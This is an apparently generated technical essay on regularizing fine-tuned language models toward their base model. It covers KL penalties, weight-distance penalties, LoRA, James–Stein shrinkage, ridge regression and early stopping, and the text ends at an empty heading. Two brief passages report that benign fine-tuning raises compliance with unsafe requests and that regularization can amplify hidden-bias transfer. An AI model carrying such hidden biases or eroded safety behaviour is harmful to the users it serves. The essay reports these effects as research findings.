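# When regularizing toward a base model removes noise but keeps the intended behavior change

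## What does it mean to regularize toward a base model, and what counts as noise?

Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of data and trains it further to change how it behaves. The starting model is called the *base model*, or reference model. Regularizing toward the base model means using a penalty or a restriction on the weights to limit how far fine-tuning can move the new model away from it.

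Such limits are common because fine-tuning seldom changes only what its trainers had in mind. Suppose that developers train a chatbot to answer more briefly. The answers get shorter, but they also get curt, losing the courtesies and explanations that users liked. When the developers repeat the training, some of the resulting chatbots occasionally reply in a language that the user did not write in. The developers would like to keep the brevity and lose the rest. A pull toward the base model may not be able to do this, because the base model was neither brief nor curt and kept to the user's language, so the pull opposes all three changes.

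### Fine-tuning and the update

Supervised fine-tuning works from examples. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer of the kind the trainers want, and training adjusts the weights so that the model gives those answers a higher probability. In the notation of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the weights start at $\Phi_0$ and end at $\Phi_0+\Delta\Phi$, and training looks for the $\Delta\Phi$ that maximizes

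$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P_{\Phi_0+\Delta\Phi}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer $y$, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. The difference $\Delta\Phi$ is the *update*.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of training on examples. A reward function scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more probable. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first used supervised learning to fine-tune a language model on Reddit posts and their summaries. They then asked people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer, and used RL to raise the language model's score. The base model for the RL stage was therefore the supervised model, not the raw pretrained one. This is still the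 usual arrangement. Lambert's textbook chapter *Regularization* gives the instruction-tuned model as the most common reference.

We can also describe an update by the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to possible answers. This description may not agree with the one based on weights, because two training runs can reach nearly the same behavior with quite different weights.

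### Three ways to hold a model near its base

The most popular limit in RL from human feedback acts on outputs. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far a distribution $P$ lies from a distribution $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and its value depends on their order. Suppose the base chatbot answers English questions in English 99 percent of the time and the fine-tuned one does so only 90 percent of the time. Counting only the language of the answer, the divergence is 0.14 nats with the fine-tuned model as $P$ and 0.07 nats with the base model as $P$. *Reverse* KL puts the model being trained first, and it grows quickly when that model often gives answers that the base model almost never gave. *Forward* KL puts the reference first,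 and it grows when the model being trained stops giving answers that were common under the reference. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL, as Lambert shows, but the reference there is the training data, so there is no penalty for moving away from the base model unless someone adds one.

The KL penalty in RL is of the reverse kind. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the reward $r$ with

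$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the base model. Averaged over the model's own answers, the subtracted term is $\beta$ times the reverse KL. If the chatbot gives a Russian answer that is now a thousand times more probable than it was under the base model, the log-ratio is 6.9. At $\beta=0.1$, one of the values that Ziegler and colleagues used, the answer loses 0.69 points of reward, on a scale that they had normalized to a variance of 1. In supervised training the KL term joins the loss directly, with a strength usually written $\lambda$.

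Regularizing toward a base model was originally meant to keep text readable. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) treated fine-tuning a sequence model as maximizing a reward while staying close to the model first learned from data. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) then rewarded chatbots for asking questions and for signs that users were enjoying themselves. Without KL control, one chatbot asked a question at every turn, ran every reply to the 30-token limit and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty, a reward for positive sentiment led to strings of repeated cheerful adverbs. Stiennon and colleagues kept the penalty in summarization for two reasons: it deters the model from producing only one kind of output, and it keeps the summaries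 close to those the reward model was trained on. Developers now differ on whether to use the penalty. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert lists recent recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents that omit it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

A penalty can also act on the weights. Ordinary weight decay amounts, in its simplest form, to a loss term $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$, which pulls every weight toward zero. A pretrained model did not start at zero, and Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, therefore moved the anchor to the pretrained weights $w^0$:

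$$\Omega(w)=\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w-w^0\|^2.$$

The experiments used image classifiers that were pretrained on very large image collections and then adapted to a new task with few labeled examples. The distance penalty was meant to preserve the pretrained features, since ordinary weight decay tends to push a network away from them.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) restricts the form of the update and puts no price on its size. Hu and colleagues froze a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and trained two thin matrices beside it:

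$$W=W_0+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k},\quad r\ll\min(d,k).$$

The product $BA$ cannot have a rank above $r$. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, and $r=4$, the adapter has about 98,000 trainable numbers in place of 151 million. The method was meant to save memory and storage. Memory use in training GPT-3 fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Because $B$ starts at zero, training begins exactly at the base model, but the formula doesn't limit how large $BA$ may grow, and even an adapter of rank 1 can move the model far from its base. Weight decay applied to $A$ and $B$ shrinks the update, so it pulls the model toward its base instead of toward zero.

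None of these methods was originally designed to remove differences between repeated runs. Li and colleagues had the closest aim, since they also wanted to control overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in a small sample of data.

### Splitting the change into three parts

Finding out what a regularizer removes takes more than one training run. Let $\Delta_i$ be the update of run $i$, where all runs follow the same recipe and differ only in the random seed, the order of the data or the sample of data. Then

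$$\Delta_i=\underbrace{s+b}_{\text{mean over runs}}+\;\varepsilon_i .$$

Here $s$ is the *intended shift*, $b$ is the *systematic side effect*, and the run's own deviation $\varepsilon_i$ is *erratic drift*, or noise. The following invented figures illustrate this for the chatbot.

| | Base model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 200 | 120 | 118 | 123 | 119 | −80 |
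| Curt answers | 5% | 31% | 34% | 30% | 33% | +27 points |
| Answers in another language | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% | +3 points |

The drop of 80 words is intended shift, and the curtness is a side effect that every run shares. The language switching is mostly drift, because run 3 lies 9 points above the mean and the others lie 3 points below it. But a fault that appears in one run in four, with no opposite fault to cancel it, leaves a small positive mean, so averaging the runs would reduce it without removing it. The mean is also an estimate, and with four independent runs it still has half the noise of a single run.

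Repeated measurement is enough to distinguish the mean from the deviations, but not $s$ from $b$. That requires a judgment about what the trainers wanted, since another company might want a curt chatbot. The three regularizers' formulas don't depend on that judgment.

### Why repetition defines noise

Much of what trainers dislike comes back each time they train, so it isn't noise. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on two harmless sets of instructions, with five seeds for each combination, and measured what share of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. The share rose substantially in every case. The size of the rise depended partly on the seed, and in the most extreme setting the share could be 0.73 or 0.82. The average rise is a side effect and only the spread around it is noise,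 so a method that removed all of the noise would still produce the average rise every time.

The reward can also produce such effects. Ziegler and colleagues found that RL consistently made their summarizers copy more. The most heavily trained ones copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news articles. The labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying.

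The same symptom can also be noise in one setting and a side effect in another. Language switching is erratic in the invented chatbot, but it looks more like a trend in RL on mathematics and code. In one *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) experiment, the model's language gradually became less consistent over training unless the developers added a reward for consistency. *Magistral* (2025) reports that English, Chinese and Russian words were frequently mixed together in early trials. Because two laboratories saw the same problem, the training method is a more likely cause than an unlucky random seed.

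Rerunning the training is the way to settle such cases, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They had spent weeks interpreting differences in accuracy between training corpora for models fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Then they trained a single configuration three times, changing only the seed, and accuracy came out at 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. That range was wider than any effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting, and five of their conclusions no longer held. The share of answers without the requested final line also varied, at 10, 41 and 3 percent. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek, with a median Greek share of 1.00. Because 1.00 is the highest possible value, this agreement is weaker evidence of a consistent change than it looks. The length of the reasoning is better evidence, at 132 to 152 words in the three runs against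 about 1,010 for the base model.

Regularization doesn't necessarily shrink a repeated change as it would shrink noise. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), weight penalties and low rank even strengthened the transfer of a hidden bias.

Repeated runs can differ in their seed or in their training data. A seed fixes the order of the training batches and the starting values of any new weights. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) averages over three seeds to tell lasting biases from chance. In the pretraining runs of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), varying either the batch order or the starting weights alone produced almost the full spread in loss. Drawing a fresh sample of data is a broader test than changing the seed. If the chatbot's short example answers all came from one brusque writer, the curtness would return under every seed but disappear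 with another writer's examples. It would count as a side effect if only the seed varied, but as drift if the data varied too, so we need to specify what varied between runs when we call a change noise.

### The matched-shift test

Any strong enough regularizer reduces drift, because it keeps the model from changing. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) likewise notes that leaving the model unchanged minimizes forgetting, the loss of abilities that the base model had. A regularizer is *selective* only if it reduces drift by a larger factor than it reduces the intended shift. For example, a penalty is not selective if it halves the spread in language switching but also makes a chatbot's answers 40 words shorter instead of 80.

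Even a selective regularizer may be unnecessary, since trainers can also stop sooner or take smaller steps. Li and colleagues described early stopping as an implicit bias toward the starting point. The test is whether the regularized model drifts less than an unregularized model that has the same intended shift but was stopped earlier or trained at a lower learning rate. For example, a penalty might leave the chatbot's answers 60 words shorter and halve the spread in language switching. It would be selective, because it kept three quarters of the intended shift but only half of the drift. But if the unregularized runs, stopped when their answers are 60 words shorter, show only a third of the original drift, early stopping is the better tool.

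Comparing methods at matched new-task scores can reverse a conclusion about which one forgets less. An often-cited comparison found that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces that result when each method runs only at its best learning rate for the new task. When lower rates are included, there is always a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that beats LoRA on both learning and forgetting. The scores also have to match closely. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), learning rates whose new-task scores were within 3 percentage points of the best could differ sharply in forgetting, and at some of them earlier abilities dropped by more than 12 points.

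Training runs with the same penalty strength $\beta$ can differ in how much of the intended shift they produce. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ and different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the base model, and in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to steer toward a chosen divergence. Even runs with equal divergence can differ in the intended shift, because one may reach that divergence by becoming brief and another partly by switching languages.

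*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) uses a design close to the one needed. It trained small models on English and then on Spanish, with and without a KL term and at several learning rates, until all of them reached the same Spanish loss. The shared loss makes the intended shift equal. However, the paper measured forgetting, which in a single run mixes side effect with drift. Isolating the drift requires repeating each condition over several seeds, matching the conditions on their mean intended shift, and reporting the spread between runs separately from the change in the mean.

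## What does shrinkage theory say can be separated?

Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied *shrinkage*, which means pulling a noisy estimate toward a fixed point to improve it. Most of their results concern averages and linear regressions, which are much simpler than language models. But the results include exact formulas for what shrinkage removes. With the base model as the fixed point, we can use these formulas to predict when a regularizer could remove noise but keep the intended behavior change.

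### One scaling factor for the whole update

Take a single fine-tuning run and write its update as $x=m+\varepsilon$, where $m=s+b$ is the mean over runs and the drift $\varepsilon$ has total variance $v$, summed over all the weights. The simplest pull multiplies the whole update by a factor $a$ between 0 and 1, which moves the model part of the way back to its base. The expected squared distance between the result and $m$ is

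$$E\|ax-m\|^2=(1-a)^2|m|^2+a^2v .$$

The first term is bias, the part of $m$ that the scaling throws away, and the second is the variance that remains. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives the best factor:

$$a^*=\frac{|m|^2}{|m|^2+v}.$$

If $|m|^2=9$ and $v=3$, the best factor is 0.75, which reduces the expected error from 3 to 2.25. Without noise, the best factor is 1, and any pull toward the base model increases the error. $|m|^2$ and $v$ can be estimated from repeated runs.

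This scaling reduces the error but doesn't separate the signal from the noise. It multiplies both $m$ and the standard deviation of the drift by 0.75, so their ratio doesn't change. A chatbot whose update we scale this way keeps three quarters of its brevity and roughly three quarters of its drift. Dividing the update by 0.75 to recover the full brevity also brings back the full drift. Any uniform factor scales both equally, so choosing a better factor can't make the scaling selective.

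### James, Stein and eighteen batters

The best factor depends on $|m|^2$, which nobody knows beforehand. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein showed how to estimate it from the noisy values themselves, as long as there are at least three of them. Suppose that we have $N$ measurements $z_i$, each with noise variance 1 around its own true value $\mu_i$. The James–Stein estimator pulls them all toward zero by the same factor:

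$$\hat\mu_i=\Big(1-\frac{N-2}{S}\Big)z_i,\qquad S=\sum_i z_i^2 .$$

When the measurements are large, $S$ is large and the factor is close to 1. Efron's book chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* has a short proof that the estimator's expected total squared error is $N-E[(N-2)^2/S]$. The raw measurements have an expected error of $N$, so the estimator has a lower expected error for every possible set of true values. This result shocked statisticians because ordinary regression uses the raw measurements.

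Any guess made in advance can replace zero as the target. If the guess is exactly right, the expected error falls to 2, however many measurements there are. If it is far off, $S$ grows, the factor approaches 1, and the pull toward the guess fades. A penalty of fixed strength pulls just as hard toward a bad guess as toward a good one.

The best-known demonstration is in Efron and Morris's *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (1975). They used the batting averages (hits divided by attempts) of 18 baseball players after their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. After a transformation that gave all the averages about the same noise variance, the estimator multiplied each player's distance from the group mean by 0.209. This shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the prediction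 for 15 of the 18 players.

Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. Efron and Morris had included him because he was an unusually good hitter and would test the method on an extreme case. He began the season at .400. The estimator shrank his average to .290, almost level with the next player's estimate of .286, but he hit .346 for the rest of the season. The raw average was 54 points too high and the shrunken one 56 points too low. His early average reflected both skill and luck, and a shrinkage factor fitted to the whole group removed most of the effect of each.

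*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* includes a simulation that shows more clearly how shrinkage can make the estimate of a large real effect less accurate. Nine of the ten true values lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. Over 1,000 repetitions, shrinkage lowered the average error for each of the nine and reduced the total from 10.12 to 8.13, but the error for the tenth nearly doubled, from 1.08 to 2.04. An intended shift much larger than the other changes in an update is in the same position as the tenth value.

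Efron and Morris's remedy, limited translation, shrinks as before but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from its raw value. With a limit of 0.68 standard deviations, Clemente's prediction became .351. In theory, this limit cuts the worst possible expected error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 for the raw average, and keeps 80 percent of the total reduction in error. But it made the prediction worse for Munson, a New York player who started at .178 and hit .316 afterwards. Full shrinkage had raised his prediction to .244, and the limit pulled it back down to .218. No one could tell from the first 45 attempts alone that Clemente's extreme average was largely real and Munson's was largely bad luck. Efron and Morris knew about Clemente from his earlier seasons.

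### Ridge regression toward the base weights

A selective method has to shrink some parts of the update more than others. The distance penalty does this, although its formula treats all weights alike. Near the weights $\hat w$ that best fit the fine-tuning data, the loss is roughly quadratic. Along one direction in which the loss has curvature $c$, the penalized loss is

$$\frac{c}{2}(w-\hat w)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}(w-w^0)^2,$$

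where $w^0$ is the base weight and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the two pulls balance, so $c(w-\hat w)+\lambda(w-w^0)=0$, and therefore

$$w-w^0=\frac{c}{c+\lambda}\,(\hat w-w^0).$$

This is *ridge regression* with the base weights in place of the usual zero. The curvature $c$ measures how tightly the data constrain the weights in that direction. If $c$ is large, a small move away from $\hat w$ makes the fit much worse. In linear regression with unit noise, the unpenalized estimate has variance $1/c$, so the directions that the data constrain least are the noisiest. The penalty shrinks those directions most. The following comparison uses $\lambda=1$ and two directions with very different curvature.

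| | $c=10$ | $c=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the shift kept | 91% | 9% |
| Noise variance without the penalty | 0.1 | 10 |
| Noise variance with the penalty | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The noise variance with the penalty is $c/(c+\lambda)^2$. The two values are equal only because 10 and 0.1 are reciprocals and $\lambda$ is 1.

Within either direction, the penalty cannot separate the shift from the noise, because it shrinks the shift and the noise's standard deviation by the same factor, to 91 percent where $c=10$ and 9 percent where $c=0.1$. It can be selective only across the two directions combined, where the standard deviation of the total noise falls from 3.18 to 0.41, or 13 percent of its original value. If the whole shift lies in the direction with $c=10$, 91 percent of it remains, and the penalty is highly selective. If the whole shift lies in the direction with $c=0.1$, only 9 percent of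 it remains alongside 13 percent of the noise, which is worse than uniform scaling. A shift divided equally between the two keeps 65 percent of its length, but nearly all of what remains is in the direction with $c=10$, so the model changes in a different way from the one the data supported.

In the chatbot example, every training answer is short, so the data probably constrain brevity strongly. If no prompt leaves the language in doubt, the data hardly constrain the choice of language, and the penalty would remove most of the drift in that choice. The curtness would survive because the same short answers contain it. If the trainers also wanted the chatbot to decline one rare kind of request but included only five examples of it, that intended behavior would have low curvature too, and the penalty would remove it along with the noise.

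The noise in this calculation comes entirely from the sample of data, because a quadratic loss with positive curvature in every direction has a single minimum, which training reaches whatever the random seed. The theory doesn't cover drift caused by the order of the batches or the starting values of new weights, and that drift may not be largest where the curvature is low, as the sampling noise is.

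Statistical theorems about ridge regression also use a different standard of success, total error, which includes both noise and lost shift. If the true shift is 1 in the direction with $c=0.1$, ridge regression reduces the expected squared error from 10 to 0.91, but it also removes 91 percent of the shift. Trainers who needed that shift would say that the fine-tuning had failed, even though the total error fell elevenfold.

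### When the same penalty suits every direction

The best factor from the start of the section can be calculated separately for each direction. For a direction with true shift $m$ and noise variance $1/c$, it is $m^2/(m^2+1/c)$, which ridge regression produces when $\lambda=1/m^2$. A single $\lambda$ is therefore right for every direction only if the shift has the same magnitude in all of them.

*Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) proves that, among penalties that can have a different strength for each weight, the uniform penalty is best only when every weight has to move equally far from its starting value. When just a few weights have to move, and there are fewer examples than weights and no noise, the error of the best uniform penalty can exceed that of a penalty tailored to each weight by an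 arbitrarily large factor. In an experiment on handwritten digits with 100 images per task, the tailored penalty performed much better when only 100 of the weights had to move, and the uniform penalty was best when all of them had to move by the same amount. However, the formula for the tailored penalty requires the true shift, which trainers do not have.

*A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a series of regression tasks and lets the penalty be a full matrix, which can penalize combinations of weights as well as individual weights. With the best such penalty, the error is of the same order as that of an ideal "oracle" estimator, which ordinary ridge regression toward the previous weights does not achieve.

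### Does it matter where the pull leads?

Ridge regression removes the same amount of noise whatever point it pulls toward. This follows from *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (Hedges, 2025), which analyzes a model trained first on a source task and then on a target task with a penalty for distance from the source weights. The model's error has three parts: bias, noise inherited from the source data, and noise from the target data. Pulling toward the source weights instead of zero changes the bias and the inherited noise but not the noise from the target data.

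In the simplest case, where the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable and the penalties are vanishingly small, the pull toward the source weights does better exactly when

$$|w_1-w_0|^2+\frac{p\,\sigma_0^2}{p-n_0-1}<|w_1|^2 .$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the true weights of the source and target tasks, $p$ is the number of weights, $n_0$ is the number of source examples, and $\sigma_0^2$ is their noise variance. Pulling toward the source model is therefore better than pulling toward zero only if the true source weights are closer to the target weights than zero is, by a margin that covers the errors in the source model. The condition does not depend on the amount of target data, so collecting more of it never changes which pull is better in this case.

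A pretrained language model will nearly always pass this test, because a network with all its weights at zero is useless. Every fine-tuning run starts from the same base model, so each run inherits the same errors. Hedges's analysis treats these errors as noise, but for the trainers they are fixed, and a stronger pull toward the base model preserves more of them.

A base model can be useful even if it is wrong. *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) finds that a pull toward a wrong point can still lower the total error if its strength is well chosen, and that points closer to the correct one leave less bias. *Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (2026) notes that the advantage can disappear when the source task is very different from the target task or the source estimate is poor.

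*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli, 2026) gives the most favorable recent result on how fast error falls as data accumulate. It studies inputs whose variance is concentrated in a few directions, more steeply for the target task than for the source. Target data then determine the model's weights very well in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest, where the distance penalty fills them in from the source model. In one setting, with $n$ target examples and $n^{0.75}$ source examples, the paper's formulas imply that the error falls roughly as $n^{-0.94}$, compared with $n^{-0.88}$ for target data alone and $n^{-0.75}$ for source data alone. No method that uses both datasets at once can improve on the combined rate.

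Two assumptions limit what this implies for fine-tuning. First, the rates hold when both tasks have the same true weights and differ only in how often each input occurs, so there is no intended shift for the penalty to suppress. Second, the combined rate beats both others only when there are fewer source examples than target examples, but language models usually see far more text in pretraining than in fine-tuning. Shabanzadeh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on educational web text and fine-tuned it on Python code. As the amount of data grew, fine-tuning could improve faster than either kind of training alone, but this advantage shrank when the model made several passes over the Python data.

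### Penalties of other shapes

A squared penalty removes the same fraction of a shift whether the shift is large or small. Other penalties remove a fraction that depends on the shift's size, so they can also separate signal from noise by size, even when the noise is equal in every direction.

Suppose that the curvature is 1 in every direction and let $z$ be the measured shift in one of them. A squared penalty with $\lambda=1$ halves it, so 10 becomes 5 and 1 becomes 0.5. A penalty on the absolute value, known as the *lasso*, minimizes $\frac12(w-z)^2+\lambda|w|$, where $w$ is now the distance from the base. Its solution subtracts a constant:

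$$w=\operatorname{sign}(z)\,\max(|z|-\lambda,\,0).$$

With $\lambda=1$, any shift of size 1 or less becomes exactly zero, and a shift of 10 becomes 9. Large shifts lose only a small share of their size, but every surviving shift is too small by the same amount, however strong the evidence for it.

Heavy-tailed priors avoid this loss. Each penalty corresponds to a prior, which is a belief, held before seeing the data, about how large the shifts are likely to be. The squared penalty corresponds to a normal distribution around the base, and the absolute-value penalty to a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially. *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals* (Carvalho, Polson and Scott, 2010) introduced the *horseshoe* prior, which gives each shift its own random scale. This produces a tall peak at zero and very long tails, so under this prior most shifts are negligible and a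 few are huge. In an example from *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (2015), one observation is 10 and all the others are pure noise. A single shrinkage factor for the whole set pulls the 10 down to about 5. The Laplace prior shrinks it too much, while the horseshoe leaves it almost intact.

Other priors and penalties also protect large coefficients from shrinkage. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) attributes the horseshoe's protection to tails that fall off as a power of the coefficient's size, which several other priors share but the Laplace prior lacks. The SCAD and MCP penalties, which *Fractional Ridge Regression* (2025) compares with the lasso, protect large coefficients too.

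Such priors can be centered on a source model. *A Bayesian shrinkage estimator for transfer learning* (2024) applies the prior to the difference between source and target parameters. When only a small share of the parameters differ and the source estimates are accurate, the method attains the lowest possible worst-case error, and the statistician does not need to know in advance which parameters differ. Karpel and Soudry showed that a uniform squared penalty can fail badly in the same situation.

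However, the size of a change doesn't reliably show whether it was intended. If one run of the chatbot acquires a strong habit of switching languages, a heavy-tailed prior would treat the habit as a real effect and leave it alone. The same prior would treat an intended shift as noise if it consisted of tiny changes to millions of weights. Much also depends on the coordinates in which size is measured. A change that touches every entry of a weight matrix may have only a few large singular values, and a threshold on those values would then keep it.

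### Early stopping as shrinkage

Stopping the training early produces nearly the same pattern as ridge regression. Gradient descent with very small steps follows $dw/dt=-c(w-\hat w)$ along a direction of curvature $c$. Starting from the base weight, it reaches

$$w(t)-w^0=\big(1-e^{-ct}\big)(\hat w-w^0)$$

at time $t$. The model learns quickly in directions that the data constrain firmly and slowly in the others, so if training stops early, the poorly constrained directions are still close to the base. With $t=1$, the direction with $c=10$ has covered more than 99.99 percent of its shift and the direction with $c=0.1$ has covered 9.5 percent. Ridge regression with $\lambda=1$ gave 91 and 9 percent.

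Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared early stopping at time $t$ with ridge regression at penalty $\lambda=1/t$. For every $t$ and whatever the inputs, early stopping's expected error in estimating the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. If both methods are tuned as well as possible and the true shift is equally likely to point in any direction, the ratio is at most 1.22. They also showed that stopping at time $t$ is exactly equivalent to applying a squared penalty of strength $c/(e^{ct}-1)$ in each direction, where $c$ is the curvature in that direction. At $t=1$, the strength is 0.95 where $c=0.1$ and 0.0005 where $c=10$.

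This makes it hard for a distance penalty to pass the matched-shift test. Suppose again that the whole shift, of size 1, lies in the direction with $c=10$. Without regularization, the shift is 0.31 times the standard deviation of the total noise. Ridge regression raises this ratio to 2.24, but early stopping raises it to 2.29 without a penalty. These results hold for plain gradient descent on a squared error. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, so the fractions will differ in practice.

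Early stopping and an L2 penalty also behave similarly when a model learns one task after another, with each penalty centered on the weights from the previous task. For many tasks drawn at random around a common average, Karpel and Soudry found that early stopping with the best step size has almost the same error as the best uniform penalty. If the tasks are identical and the labels contain no noise, it is best not to stop early. For noisy labels, *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best fixed penalty grows in proportion to $T/\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of tasks. This makes it about 33 times stronger for 1,000 tasks than for 10, so a penalty tuned on a short series of fine-tuning stages could be much too weak for a long one.

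### The KL penalty as a weighted squared penalty

The KL penalty acts on outputs, but for small updates it reduces to a squared penalty on the weights. The divergence is zero when the update $\Delta$ is zero and positive otherwise, so its expansion has no linear term and begins with

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{w^0+\Delta}\,\|\,\pi_{w^0})\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\!\top}F\,\Delta,\qquad F=E\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)^{\!\top}\big].$$

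The matrix $F$ is the *Fisher information*, averaged over prompts and over the base model's own answers. It is large in directions where a small weight change alters the output probabilities a lot. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) uses this expansion to interpret the KL penalty as a normal prior centered on the base model. The prior is narrow in directions that strongly affect the outputs and wide in the others.

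Forward and reverse KL have the same quadratic approximation, so the difference between them matters only for larger updates. If a chatbot's share of non-English answers rises from 1 to 1.1 percent, the approximation and both exact divergences are about 0.00005 nats. If the share rises from 1 to 10 percent, the approximation gives 0.41 nats, nearly three times the exact reverse KL and nearly six times the exact forward KL.

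With Fisher information $f$ in a direction, the share of the shift that survives changes from $c/(c+\lambda)$ to

$$\frac{c}{c+\lambda f},$$

provided that the curvature and the Fisher information have the same principal directions. What counts now is the ratio of $c$ to $f$. With $\lambda=1$, a direction with $c=0.1$ keeps only 9 percent of its shift under a distance penalty, but it keeps 91 percent under a KL penalty if $f=0.01$. Its noise stays too. That noise does little harm on the prompts where the trainers measure the divergence, but it may affect answers to other prompts.

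In supervised fine-tuning, the training loss is a log-probability, so for a small update its curvature is close to the Fisher information on the training prompts. If the KL penalty uses those same prompts, $c$ and $f$ are nearly equal in every direction, and every direction keeps a share of about $1/(1+\lambda)$. The penalty then shrinks the whole update almost uniformly and can't selectively remove noise.

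For forward KL and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, the result is exact even for large updates. Let $p$ be the distribution of answers in the training data for a given prompt. The loss $-\sum_y p(y)\log\pi(y)+\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ has its minimum at

$$\pi(y)=\frac{p(y)+\lambda\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the model ends up halfway between the data and the base model on every answer, so it keeps half of the intended shift and half of each random quirk in the data sample. Measuring the penalty on other prompts makes the two shrink by different amounts, because $f$ can then be large in directions where the fine-tuning data leave $c$ small.

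## How much of a fine-tuning update is noise?

Trainers can estimate the squared length of the mean update, $|m|^2$, and the variance of the drift, $v$, by repeating a run. These two quantities set the best scaling factor. The clearest example comes from image classifiers. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned the same model 50 times, changing only the random seed, which controlled the order of the training images and the random alterations made to them.

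### Fifty runs around one center

The base model was CLIP ViT-B/32, a small version of a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Each run fine-tuned it to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset, into 1,000 categories. Jang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, which show the same kinds of objects in sketches, sculptures or unfamiliar scenes. They then averaged the weights of all 50 models and treated the average as the center of the runs.

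| Models averaged | Distance from the center | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.13 | 79.72% | 46.37% |
| 2 | 9.19 | 80.24% | 47.76% |
| 3 | 7.44 | 80.35% | 48.18% |
| 5 | 5.63 | 80.47% | 48.53% |
| 50 | 0 | 80.59% | 48.85% |

The single models all lie at almost the same distance from the center, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. This is normal for noise in many dimensions, because the sum of millions of small independent deviations hardly varies from run to run. If the runs' deviations are independent, the distance should fall as $1/\sqrt N$ when we average $N$ models. That predicts 9.29 for two models. The measured distance is slightly smaller, 9.19, because the two models are among the 50 that define the center. Correcting for this overlap gives 9.19, 7.43 and 5.63 for two, three and five models, which match the measurements almost exactly.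 By the same calculation, the 50-model average is itself about 1.9 from the center that infinitely many runs would have.

Jang and colleagues also added random noise to the center, layer by layer, matching its size to the deviations of real runs. The resulting models were about as accurate on ImageNet as the fine-tuned ones, so a run's own deviation from the center seems to contain nothing useful for this task.

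### What the cosine between two runs measures

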